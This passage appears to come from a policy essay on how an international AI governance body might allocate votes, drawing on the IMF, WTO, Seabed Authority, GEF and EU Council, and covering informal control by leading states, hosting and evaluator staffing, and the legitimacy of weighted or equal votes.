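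Each Council member has one vote. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two thirds of those voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three investors can therefore block a proposal that 33 members support, but two cannot, because a tie within a chamber does not count as opposition.

UNCLOS Debate, an online collection of arguments about the treaty, traces this system to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration. The 1994 terms also reserve a seat among the consumers for the state that had the largest economy when the Law of the Sea convention took effect in November of that year. Because the date is fixed, this criterion in effect names the United States, which would get the seat whenever it joins and keep it even if China's economy became larger.

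The negotiators made other concessions. States no longer had to finance a mine for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. Developing countries would seek mining technology on commercial terms, and market principles replaced the original production controls. The Assembly, where every member has one vote, needed the Council's recommendation before it could act on financial matters or any matter within the Council's powers. Wolfrum (1995) observed that the agreement greatly strengthened this practice of having one body propose a decision and another make it.

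The United States signed the agreement in 1994 but is still not a member. Critics of the agreement argue, in UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto*, that only four seats go to the largest investors and that a majority could label a substantive question procedural to avoid needing the higher majority. They are right that the United States would have no general veto, since it would need two allies in its chamber. Relabelling is less of a danger than they suggest, because under Article 161 of the convention a disputed question needs the higher majority unless the Council decides otherwise by that same majority. The Council also adopts its mining rules by consensus, so the United States could block those rules by itself.

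The terms on which the United States would join depend on the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition to the Law of the Sea Convention, just enough to defeat it. They opposed it despite concessions that had satisfied several American administrations, and some objected to the International Seabed Authority itself, which no change to its voting rules would have resolved.

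The Council also has a special procedure that favours mining applicants. If its technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally goes ahead after 60 days. Deadlock therefore helps the applicant, whereas under the ordinary rule it helps whoever opposes a proposal.

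### Counting contributions or population as well as states

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) finances environmental projects, mainly in developing countries. It began under the World Bank's weighted voting, which developing countries objected to, and governments restructured it in 1994, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025). Its Council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most members represent several countries.

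The result of a formal vote depends on the number of countries in favour and their contributions, not on seats. Under the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that have together made 60 per cent of the contributions. The recipients therefore can't pass a decision alone, and the donors need many of them to agree. A Council member casts a vote for each country it represents and can split these votes. Any Council member can demand a vote, but only after all practicable efforts to reach consensus have failed.

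A donor would need more than 40 per cent of the contributions to block a decision alone. The GEF counts everything a country has given since the fund began, which protects the influence of early donors. If one country gave 60 of the first 100 units and then stopped, it could block decisions until the others had added another 50. An AI body that counted compute contributions this way would still give countries voting weight for chips that no longer worked.

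In the EU Council, where member governments vote on EU laws, a proposal must meet thresholds for both states and population. According to Forethought, it needs the support of 55 to 72 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The 55 per cent threshold applies when the proposal comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Votes on tax and security still require unanimity.

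The EU treaty also requires a blocking minority to include at least four states, so that the few largest members cannot block a proposal by themselves. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's population, which would otherwise be enough to defeat a proposal on the population count, but the proposal passes if only those three object.

Members outvoted under a double majority may still refuse to comply. In 2015 the Council of the EU adopted a plan to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers, over the votes of four states. Hungary was one of the four and accepted none. The EU's court ruled in 2020 that Hungary had broken the law. An AI body would probably lack such a court, and its largest member would be far harder to pressure than Hungary.

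### Tightening a training limit

Suppose an AI body has 100 member states and wants to tighten its limit on the compute developers may use to train a model. The United States, with 72 per cent of the members' compute, objects. The table assumes that everyone votes and that the United States has a seat on any smaller council. The population figures assume that the members include nearly all the world's people.

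| Rule the body copies | Support needed to pass | Smallest opposition that includes the United States and can block |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board, simple majority | 18 of 35 governors | The United States and 17 others |
| IAEA Board, two thirds | 24 of 35 governors | The United States and 11 others |
| Seabed Council | 24 of 36 members, with no chamber opposed | The United States and two others in its chamber |
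| GEF, counting compute instead of money | 60 states with 60 per cent of the compute | The United States alone |
| EU Council | 55 states with 65 per cent of the population | The United States, China, India and one other |
| EU Council, counting compute instead of people | 55 states with 65 per cent of the compute, or any 97 states | The United States and any three others |

The IAEA's simple majority would be the fastest rule, since the governors could pass the new limit at a single meeting. It might also achieve the least, because the United States could ignore the result or stop taking part, as it did at the IAEA in 1982. The body would then have to negotiate a US return before the limit had much effect.

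Chambers protect leading states as a group more than they protect any one of them. If the four largest holders of compute formed a chamber, three of them would have to oppose the new limit to block it. The United States and China would need one more state, and if China supported the limit, the United States would need both of the others. Seeking consensus could also take a long time. In 2021 Nauru used a clause that gave the Seabed Council two years to finish its rules for commercial mining, and the Council missed the deadline.

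The GEF's rule would let the United States delay the new limit for as long as it objected. But the United States could not loosen the existing limit without the support of 59 other states, and any 41 states could stop it. That is close to the amount of control its contribution of restraint would justify. The EU's version with compute would give the United States less power to block proposals, since it would need three allies to do so. It might accept this if it trusted a few close allies to share its view of most proposals.

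Delay would favor a state that blocked a stricter limit, because the existing limit would become looser without any vote. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, a limit fixed in computing operations would allow about 2.4 times as much effective training after six months and 36 times as much after two years.

Founders could make delay favor stricter limits by borrowing the Seabed Authority's procedure for mining plans. A stricter limit recommended by technical experts would take effect after 60 days unless two thirds of the council, with a majority in every chamber, rejected it. The United States would probably not accept this procedure for permanent limits, but it might for temporary ones that lapsed after a few months unless members renewed them by a double majority of states and compute.

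## Control outside the voting rules

The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes in the IMF, too few to win an ordinary vote without allies. Yet there is evidence that the IMF has gone easier on borrowers the United States wanted to help. Because of this kind of informal control, giving each member of an AI body one vote would not guarantee equal control.

### Ordinary times and exceptions

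In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone describes how organisations follow their formal rules in ordinary times, while the leading state uses informal procedures to override those rules when it cares intensely about an issue. The other members tolerate this as long as it is rare, because the formal rules normally give them more say than their power alone would.

*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of power. Structural power comes from an attractive outside option that would hurt other states if the leading state used it. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get a result by going around normal channels, for example by lobbying the organisation's head. Using informal power always has some drawback, usually bad publicity, and the theory depends on that drawback being neither too small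 nor too large.

Suppose an organisation takes 100 decisions a year. On 95 of them, the leading state gains 1 unit if the organisation follows its rules and 2 if the state overrides them. On the other five, the state loses 10 units under the rules and gains 10 from an override. The other members together gain 1 unit from each decision taken under the rules and lose 3 from each override. Outside the organisation, the leading state would get 90 units a year and the other members together would get 78.

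| Cost of each override to the leading state | Decisions it would override | It would get | The others would get | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 100 | 240 | −300 | The others leave |
| 3 | The five critical ones | 130 | 80 | Everyone stays |
| 15 | The five critical ones | 70 | 80 | The leading state leaves |

If the leading state could never override the rules, it would get only 45 units and would leave. The others would accept five overrides a year but not six, because six would give them 76 units. Every state stays if the cost of an override is above 1 unit and no more than 11.

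Founders can influence how hard it is to meddle in an institution's decisions. Stone argues that meddling is harder where judges decide, because they have to justify their rulings in legal terms, and easier where an executive has wide discretion. He expects more informality when power is very unequal and the leading state's interests are volatile, and both conditions hold for AI.

### Evidence from IMF loans

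The IMF lends on conditions, which are policy changes the borrower promises to make. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) describes how the United States could influence them. The managing director presents each loan to the Executive Board, which can't amend it and almost always approves it unanimously. A state that wants different terms therefore has to intervene while the staff are still negotiating. Board members don't see the confidential papers that set the negotiators' limits, but the American member routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips. The IMF's location in Washington also helps the United States.

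Stone tested the theory on the 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002, using American foreign aid as a sign that the United States valued a borrower. Recipients of American aid were 39 per cent more likely to have a programme approved, while aid from other rich countries made no detectable difference. Conditions fall into 19 types in the IMF's records, and about six types applied in an average month. For a financially vulnerable borrower with a capable government, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) was associated with about a third fewer types of condition, or roughly four instead of six.

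The effect appeared only when borrowers were at least as vulnerable as average. In the few cases where they were less vulnerable, aid recipients faced more conditions, not fewer. Stone attributes this to governments saving their influence in Washington for emergencies. This pattern is stronger evidence than the average effect, because a hidden difference between aid recipients and other countries would not easily explain why the advantage depended on a borrower's vulnerability.

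Stone's study for the IMF's evaluation office, *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, examined six crises between 1995 and 2001, including those in Mexico, South Korea and Russia. In these crises the IMF waived its normal loan limit of 300 per cent of the borrower's quota, and senior finance officials from the G-7 (seven large rich economies) settled the loan amounts informally, usually on a conference call. The United States played a central role each time, though in most cases it wanted much the same as the other G-7 members and the IMF staff.

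That overlap makes American control hard to measure. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, argue that researchers have overstated it by using UN votes to measure how close borrowers are to the United States. Between 1981 and 2017, distance from the United States in UN voting had a correlation of only −0.07 with loan size. When they measured closeness by shared treaties and memberships of organisations instead, the apparent favouritism weakened and sometimes reversed. Closeness to the five largest shareholders together often explained lending as well as closeness to the United States did.

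The criticism weakens Stone's 2008 test less, which relied on aid and found no significant effect of UN voting. But the criticism suggests that the United States gets its way most reliably when its main partners agree. Copelovitch and Powers add that American power outside the IMF can be a handicap inside it, since other members may expect the United States to try its own rescue first.

### Leaders and staff

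By convention, a European heads the IMF and an American heads the World Bank. Neither organisation's treaty requires this, but every permanent head since the 1940s has fitted the pattern. Voting shares also support the convention at the IMF, where the United States, Japan, Britain and the euro area hold about 48 per cent of the votes. A candidate they all opposed would need the support of nearly every other member.

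The UN General Assembly has tried to prevent countries from holding senior posts by convention. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* cites the Assembly's general rule that a senior official's successor should come from a different country. But The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes long-standing monopolies held by four permanent members of the Security Council, with France heading peacekeeping, the United States political affairs, Russia counter-terrorism and Britain humanitarian aid.

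Parízek and Stephen, in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*, call staffing a major means of informal influence, with a Western bias. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, having a national as head or deputy head raised the growth of a country's professional staff in that agency by about 4 percentage points a year. A country that began with 100 staff would have about 20 more after five years. Having a national in these posts had no such effect on clerical and support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally.

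Small states can use this channel too. Relative to population, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland had the most nationals in senior posts in the UN Secretariat between 1947 and 2007. But a government can waste the opportunity. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) argue that populist leaders prefer political appointees to technical experts, which may please their supporters but leaves the leaders with less capable people inside the organisation.

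Sometimes an organisation's managers seek the support of powerful states. In a model by Clark, Dolan and Hanson, managers of international financial institutions assign their best staff to the most important member states to secure those states' cooperation. A powerful state could thus get better treatment without asking for it.

### Money with instructions attached

A donor can earmark a contribution by specifying what the organisation may spend it on. In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (2020), a study of climate finance, Graham and Serdaru found that earmarked funding replaces weighted voting where norms of equality are strong. Donors that can't get extra votes over a common fund instead keep control of their own contributions.

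Earmarking a contribution for a particular use can give a donor more certain control than votes would. Suppose a state provides 40 of a fund's 100 units. If the fund pools the money and allocates votes in proportion to contributions, the state has 40 per cent of the votes and needs allies to pass anything. If every member has one vote but donors may earmark, the state alone decides how the fund spends those 40 units, although the other members can refuse the money.

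Core contributions to the UN Development Programme, which donors do not earmark for particular uses, fell to $442 million in 2025, according to the United Nations. They made up 9 per cent of all contributions, the lowest share in the programme's six decades. Across the UN system, core contributions fell by 27 per cent that year, the largest annual drop on record, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026). As core funding shrinks, equal votes on a governing board apply to less of the money.

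### Consensus and drafting at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts decisions by consensus, so any member at the meeting can block a proposal. Formally, Chad has the same power to block as the United States. If consensus fails, the WTO's treaty lets members vote, with one vote each, but they almost never do.

Members who draft a proposal can shape its terms in their favor before it reaches the full membership. The WTO's director-general has traditionally invited a few dozen delegations to "Green Room" meetings to work out difficult texts. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 units in total and failure is worth nothing to anyone. Two large members could draft terms that gave each of them 40 units and left 20 for 100 smaller members to share. Each small member would get only 0.2 units, but blocking the deal would leave it with nothing and might anger the other members.

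Large members can also make failure to reach an agreement worse for the others. At the end of the negotiations that created the WTO in 1995, the United States and the European Community left the previous trade agreement and joined the new one. Countries that rejected the new terms would have lost the old agreement's guarantee of access to the two largest markets. Stone calls the WTO's creation an interesting study in how the United States and Europe used informal power.

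Some of the large members now want to change the consensus rule. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, sets out the competing proposals:

- The EU would allow members to set aside some objections, or require reasons for them, if the objector had no obligations under the decision and its interests were unaffected.
- Argentina would require a state that objected to adding an agreement among a subset of members to cite a vital national interest in writing.
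- The United States would let a subset of members start such an agreement outside the WTO and bring it in later, once enough members had joined.
- India, the African Group and the least developed countries would keep the present rule.

At a meeting on 22 July 2026, most developing countries rejected any change, according to *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network that relied on unnamed participants. These countries argued that the real problems were unkept promises and unequal existing agreements. The EU also raised the idea of a small high-level steering group, which would shift more of the drafting to fewer participants.

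Consensus seems to protect weak states well against new obligations, but it does little to help them get what they want, such as lower farm subsidies in rich countries. Weak states can also protect the consensus rule itself, since Naidu notes that every member must accept any amendment to it. Stone's theory might suggest that they are defending a rule that mainly disguises control by others, but large members would have little reason to change the rule if they always got their way under it.

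### Favours for votes

Where members do vote, a rich state can offer others something in return for their votes. Kuziemko and Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it took an elected seat on the UN Security Council. Stone cites their finding that the extra aid came especially before critical votes. That timing suggests the United States was paying for influence, because a country's poverty does not change with the Council's agenda.

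States can also trade favours through other organisations. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, cites an account in which Zimbabwe, while on the Council in 1992, reversed its opposition to an American-sponsored resolution on Iraq after the IMF threatened it with new loan conditions. Copelovitch and Powers note, however, that some researchers accept the link between Council seats and loans but think explicit vote-buying rarely if ever happens.

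Members of an AI body might receive chips or access to models instead of aid. This would be hard to detect, since a government can approve an export licence for many reasons.

### Threats to leave

A leading state can also threaten to withhold its dues or withdraw. Under the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach the dues for the previous two full years. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget each year, so it could hold back almost 44 per cent of one year's budget and still vote in the Assembly. The arrears would not affect its vote on the Security Council.

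The Trump administrations withdrew from several UN bodies, including UNESCO, the Human Rights Council and the World Health Organization (WHO). The United States left the WHO in January 2026 without paying all its dues. Stone argues that a state with good outside options benefits most from them when it doesn't have to use them. A state that leaves gives up its votes and most of its inside information, and it cannot threaten to leave again unless it rejoins. Leaving may still make its threats more believable elsewhere.

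### Expertise and the value of extra votes

Malis and colleagues offer one explanation of why a powerful state might leave. In the 2026 version of their model, an organisation's staff look for projects to fund, such as dams or power stations. Each project has some value for development and some political value to the hegemon, the most powerful member. The staff estimate the development value, and greater expertise makes their estimate more accurate. If they recommend a project, they share the estimate, and the members, including the hegemon, decide by weighted simple majority.

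The hegemon's votes change how much support the staff need from everyone else:

| Hegemon's share of all votes | Share of the other votes needed if it is in favour | Share needed if it is against |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 56% |
| 16% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 45% | 9% | 91% |

The staff therefore recommend some weaker projects that the hegemon likes and hold back some better ones that it dislikes, even when nobody pressures them. When the staff have more expertise, the other members follow their recommendations more often, so the hegemon's votes have less effect on the outcome and extra votes are worth less to it. The other members see no reason to contribute if the staff have too little expertise, but the hegemon may leave if the staff have too much. The other members can gain by giving the hegemon some extra votes, because the staff then become more willing to recommend projects.

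These results depend on strong assumptions. The staff care only about getting projects approved, and they report their estimates truthfully. In the main version, the hegemon cares only about a project's political value, though an appendix relaxes this. No member can pass or block a project alone, and members can't trade votes, which excludes the favours described above.

The hegemon's limited power in the model fits the record on ordinary loans. Malis and colleagues cite an American report from April 1978 on more than 500 loans that international financial institutions had voted on since January 1977. The United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 went through. The country also cast more than 100 votes against development bank loans on environmental grounds between 1992 and 1996, and nearly always lost. Stone's theory would also predict these results for matters not important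 enough to justify an override.

### Hosts, evaluators and access to models

An AI body would need people who could test advanced models, computers to run the tests and access to the models. The leading AI powers could supply or withhold all of these whatever the voting rules. They could therefore influence the secretariat's expertise, which Malis and colleagues treat as fixed when they analyse day-to-day decisions. A state that feared an expert secretariat could keep it from gaining expertise without leaving the body.

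Suppose a body whose members have equal votes has 20 evaluators, 12 of them on loan from the American government and American companies. A full test of a new model requires 10 evaluators. If the lenders recalled their people before a test they disliked, the remaining eight could not complete it. No member would have cast a veto, and the official reason might be a staff shortage. A company could also prevent a full test by giving evaluators only a restricted version of the model, and a government could do so by delaying a licence for the chips they needed.

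The host state would also control visas, and its citizens could take jobs without moving abroad. In the 1950s, Americans held 20 to 25 per cent of the senior posts in the UN Secretariat, partly because it was hard to recruit people from other continents to New York. China has offered to host WAICO, the organisation it proposed in 2025, in Shanghai.

Founders could limit these forms of control by paying evaluators from compulsory dues, recruiting them from many countries and putting a right of access to models into the treaty. They could also require the secretariat to record its contacts with governments and report every test it had to abandon. Stone concluded from the IMF crises that publicity is the best protection for an institution's independence, and recommended that the IMF release its internal papers once they were no longer in use. An AI body would have to keep some details of dangerous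 models secret, but it could still disclose who had intervened and when.

### Hidden control or open weighting

In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the other members get 80 units a year under equal votes with five overrides. They would also get 80 if openly weighted votes let the leading state win only those five decisions. Their benefit depends on how often the leading state prevails, which they may not know if its control is hidden. If it secretly overrode 15 decisions while they believed it had overridden five, they would get 40 units, well below the 78 they could get outside, and would stay only because of that mistaken belief.

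Voting weights written into a treaty avoid this problem, since members can calculate one another's voting power and refuse a treaty that gives them too little. The drawback is that the leading state can use its extra votes routinely, on minor matters as well as vital ones, without giving anything up. Written privileges can also outlast the power that justified them, as the vetoes on the Security Council have. Informal influence tends to fade when a state no longer has the money or technology that others need.

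Some weak states would fare better than others under hidden control. A borrower on good terms with the US government could get easier terms from the IMF, while other borrowers had to meet the usual conditions. An AI body might similarly overlook a violation by an ally of the leading power and punish the same violation by another state. Weak states that are not allied with the leading power therefore have the most to gain from open rules.

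The choice also depends on the body's task. Hidden influence over a research fund might send a grant to the wrong laboratory, which members could tolerate. In a body that limits AI training, members comply partly because they trust its findings about whether others comply. If a leading state could quietly suppress a finding, members might keep to the limit without knowing that a rival had broken it. Weak members of such a body would probably do better to give the leading state a written right to suspend a few decisions a year, with published reasons, in exchange for equal votes on everything else and no power over findings. The leading state might prefer hidden influence because it could deny using it.

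## Equal states or votes by contribution

If an AI treaty openly gave the United States more votes than other members, those members could calculate how much control they were giving up. They would still have to decide whether the arrangement was legitimate. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules and penalize violations, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. People can be wrong in either direction, so a survey can't settle whether unequal votes are justified, and even a sound argument for them may not persuade anyone.

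### The case for equal votes

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. This makes states equal in law but does not entitle them to equal votes everywhere, since Article 27 of the Charter gives five of them a veto. States can also consent to unequal terms, as nearly all of them have by joining the IMF. *Asymmetric design rules, voting, and power* quotes the legal scholar Nico Krisch, who argued that international law tends to leave superiority to politics rather than recognise it formally. The main effect of sovereign equality is that a state that wants extra votes has to give the others a reason to agree, since no state has authority over another because of its size.

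The moral case for equal votes is that weighted voting gives more formal power to the states that already have the most informal power. A powerful state can already influence an institution through money, staff and threats to leave, while a small state may have little except its vote.

People also seem entitled to a say in decisions that could seriously harm them, whether or not they can pay for one. But this argument supports equal votes only if the stakes are roughly equal. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view, which implies that law made by equal votes is illegitimate when the stakes are unequal.

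One vote per state also gives countries equal weight regardless of population. India has about 1.45 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, so a Tuvaluan has about 145,000 times as much voting weight as an Indian. Defenders can reply that treaties bind states as units and that some federations also give their member states equal votes. Wyoming and California, for example, each have two US senators, though California has about 67 times as many people. But the United States also has a House with seats allocated by population, and the UN has no equivalent chamber.

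Equal voting also gives each state's vote to its government, which may not represent its people. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if a government systematically violates its citizens' human rights, its consent can't make an institution legitimate, because the government has no legitimacy to pass on.

### The case for votes by contribution

Members that pay most of an institution's budget bear most of the cost of its mistakes. If members that pay little can outvote them, the majority can approve spending it would not approve with its own money. The US Congress acted on this concern in 1985 by passing the Kassebaum Amendment, which would cut American dues to the UN by a fifth unless members' budget votes were weighted by contribution. The General Assembly kept equal votes but agreed the next year to seek consensus on the budget.

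The same reasoning applies to duties. A limit on AI training would burden the United States heavily and Tuvalu hardly at all, so equal votes would let states impose a burden they barely share.

Unequal votes can also be defended as a way to get the leading powers to join, whether or not they deserve more votes. If those powers stay out, the institution achieves little, and weak states lose the protection they wanted from it. Buchanan and Keohane make the related point that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states' dominance inside institutions than from what those states do outside them. Someone who cared only about weak states could therefore favour unequal votes.

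This argument justifies only as much extra control as a leading power needs to join. In the earlier three-state example, state A was better off joining with any share of control above 50 per cent, though it could have demanded almost 80. The need for A's participation therefore justifies 51 per cent but not 79. In real negotiations, nobody knows exactly how much control the leading power needs, and that power has an incentive to exaggerate it.

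Contributing money gives a member a stronger claim to decide how that money is spent than to decide what other people may do. A donor to a hospital can reasonably ask how it spends the donation, but the donation doesn't entitle them to decide who else in town may smoke. O'Neill and Peleg describe a compromise, "voting by count and account", which requires both a majority of members and a majority of contributions. It reflects the idea that an organisation should act only with the support of both its important members and its general membership.

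### Taxpayers and states

In a democracy, rich citizens usually pay more tax than poor ones but have the same vote. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, contrast this with international institutions that give more votes to states that pay more. Countries once did the same with citizens, though few people today would defend that on the grounds that richer citizens paid more tax. Between 1865 and 1911, Sweden gave people votes according to their taxes, property and income, and in some municipalities one voter had more than half of all the votes.

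Druschke and Nievas collected data on more than 60 international organisations since 1920. They divided the world's people into fifths by the average income of their countries. The countries in the richest fifth hold close to 70 per cent of the votes in the IMF. Relative to GDP, 1 per cent of the votes costs the poorest fifth about 26 times as much as the richest fifth at the IMF, and about 21 times as much at the World Bank.

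The ratio of 26 is weaker evidence of unfairness than it appears. Suppose a rich group of countries has a GDP of 2,600 units and a poor group has 100, and each pays 1 per cent of its GDP into a fund. The fund then has 27 units, so 1 per cent of the votes costs 0.27 units, which is about 0.01 per cent of the rich group's GDP and 0.27 per cent of the poor group's. The ratio is 26 even though both groups pay the same share of their GDP. When every vote has the same price, the ratio measures only how much larger the rich group's economy is.

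Their figures on total payments are more informative. Relative to GDP, poor countries have paid more capital into the IMF than rich ones. At the UN, where dues mostly follow ability to pay and don't determine votes, income groups paid similar shares of GDP until about 1970. Rich countries have since come to pay more. The two kinds of payment are not quite comparable, though, because the UN spends its members' dues each year, while an IMF quota is more like a deposit, which the member keeps as an asset and can borrow against.

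Druschke and Nievas also reject the claim that large contributors will take part only if they get extra control. They point out that rich countries have stayed in the UN even though every state has an equal vote in the General Assembly. This is a good answer for bodies that mostly make recommendations, but it is less convincing for bodies with binding powers, because the leading states have vetoes on the Security Council, which can make binding decisions. The United States also used political pressure to get a ceiling on its UN dues, so even in the UN it did not simply pay according to its means.

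Contribution-based votes may also affect who benefits. According to Druschke and Nievas, about 67 per cent of IMF lending goes to countries closely aligned with the G7, though these countries have about 6 per cent of the developing world's population. At the UN, countries closely aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council receive about 20 per cent of the funds, which is much closer to their share of population. Druschke and Nievas describe these as systematic patterns and don't claim to have proved cause and effect. The IMF lends to countries in crisis, and a few very large loans can dominate its total.

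The comparison with taxpayers has a further difficulty for defenders of sovereign equality. Democracies give equal votes to people, so the comparison supports votes by population at least as well as one vote per state. Schwartzberg (2004) proposed a formula for the UN that combines all three principles. A state's voting weight would be the average of its percentage shares of population (P), contributions to the budget (C) and membership (M):

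Weighted vote = (P + C + M) ÷ 3

Each of the 193 member states has a share of membership of about 0.52 per cent. The table applies the formula to approximate current figures, first using UN dues as the contribution and then using the compute on a state's territory.

| | Share of population | Votes using UN dues | Votes using compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 9% | 26% |
| China | 17% | 13% | 9% |
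| India | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

China would have more votes than the United States in the first version and about a third as many in the second. With compute in the formula, the United States would have barely enough votes to block a decision that needed three quarters of the votes, but too few to block one that needed two thirds. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) also propose General Assembly voting weights that reflect population and economic size. Such formulas make the compromise between principles explicit, but they don't justify giving each principle exactly a third of the weight.

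### How unfair can a legitimate institution be?

Buchanan and Keohane offer a middle position. They argue that legitimacy should be a lower standard than justice, because states disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it. They propose three tests:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
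- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would provide significantly more without excessive costs of transition.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more tests it passes and the more fully it passes them. Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It must give outsiders enough information to judge its work and challenge its goals.

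An AI body with weighted votes could pass all three tests. If the United States would join only with extra votes, and no body could make AI much safer without it, the weighted body would have the comparative benefit. It would lose that justification if a fairer arrangement became feasible. Hidden control is harder to reconcile with integrity than open weighting is. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the IMF's leniency towards borrowers with powerful patrons.

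A weak state's signature doesn't prove that a treaty's terms are fair. A small democracy would suffer serious harm if it stayed out of the WTO, so its membership is hardly voluntary. The same could be true of an AI treaty that controlled access to chips.

Their presumption about consent covers only democratic states, so China's refusal to join would not count against an AI body. But a training limit without China might achieve so little that the body would fail on comparative benefit, and China could then use its importance alone to bargain for control.

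Buchanan and Keohane concede that a ban on violating basic rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate institutions unfairly and take too much of the benefit. They therefore ask institutions to justify their policies publicly and keep their terms open to revision. They consider accountability alone insufficient, since the World Bank has been highly accountable to its largest donors.

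That response is weakest when the states with more votes can block changes to the voting weights. The IMF's outdated voting weights are public, yet the members that gain from them can still prevent a change. To meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the founders of an AI body would need to ensure that the favoured states could not block revisions indefinitely.

### What publics and officials accept

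Public opinion in the leading state matters because its legislature has to approve the money and often the treaty. *At What Cost?* (Brutger and Clark 2021) reports a July 2020 experiment with about 1,875 American adults. All of them read about the goals of either the UN or the World Bank. Some also read about American influence in that institution, such as the veto on the UN Security Council, some about how much the United States pays, and some about both.

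Information about cost lowered support for funding by 0.155 points on a five-point scale. Information about influence raised it by 0.101 points, though the evidence for that effect is weaker (p = 0.074). Among people who read both, the effects roughly cancelled out. A government that defends its payments by citing the influence they bring may therefore do little more than regain the support it loses by mentioning the cost.

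The average combines different reactions from conservatives and liberals to learning about American influence. For the World Bank, the effect was 0.54 points more favourable among conservatives than among liberals. For the UN, the gap was 0.32 points and not statistically significant. Liberals reacted slightly negatively, and Brutger and Clark estimate that about two thirds of their reaction came from seeing the organisation as less fair. *Institutional Design, Information Transmission, and Public Opinion* reports a similar division in two survey experiments on trade agreements, where Republican voters strongly favoured an American veto and Democrats preferred equal voting rules. An American government that won extra votes in an AI body could therefore gain support among Republican voters but lose it among Democrats.

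Views in other countries depend partly on who gains. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between imaginary versions of the UN. The 7,610 respondents did not, on average, want to abolish vetoes, according to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*. People in China, Russia and the United States, which have vetoes, tended to support keeping their own, while people in the other three countries disliked the present arrangement. Both groups favoured giving vetoes to more major countries, which would make decisions harder to pass. They also liked the idea of a second UN chamber elected directly by citizens.

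Elites seem to care less about their own state's voice than diplomats often claim. For *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, Tallberg and Verhaegen surveyed 722 politicians, officials, business managers and other elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States between 2017 and 2019 about their confidence in eight institutions. In a closer analysis of the IMF, the Security Council and the UN climate convention, respondents who thought their state had more influence in an institution did not have more confidence in it. Confidence was higher among those who found an institution democratic, effective and fair.

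That result gives a leading power reason to doubt that extra votes will win lasting support at home, but it does not show that voting rules are unimportant. A respondent who calls the IMF unfair may have its voting weights in mind, even without wanting more votes for their own country. People who already trust an institution may also be more likely to call it fair. The survey also left out China, whose complaint about its IMF votes is among the best known.

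Panke, Polat and Hohlstein's *Who performs better?* (2022) studied how people who work at international organisations rate those organisations' legitimacy and ability to solve problems. In Forethought's summary, they rated regional organisations, and those where diplomats deliberate, higher on both. Organisations with consensus rules got lower ratings for solving problems. They would thus see two disadvantages in a universal AI body that decided everything by consensus, though their ratings can't show what would have happened under another rule.

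The public cares about an institution's results as well as its procedures. In an experiment covering seven organisations and four countries, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that information about either could change citizens' views. Climate institutions may be an exception. *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* suggests that opinions of the UN climate convention depend more on people's existing beliefs than on its institutional qualities. If AI became as divisive as climate change, a fairer voting rule might win over few of an AI body's opponents.

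### What dissatisfied states do

States that consider an institution unfair can challenge it through other multilateral institutions instead of obeying it or leaving. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), describe two ways dissatisfied coalitions do this. In regime shifting, they move the issue to an existing body with more favourable rules, as developing countries did around 2000 when they took their objections to the WTO's patent rules on medicines to the World Health Organization. In competitive regime creation, they create a new body. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewables.

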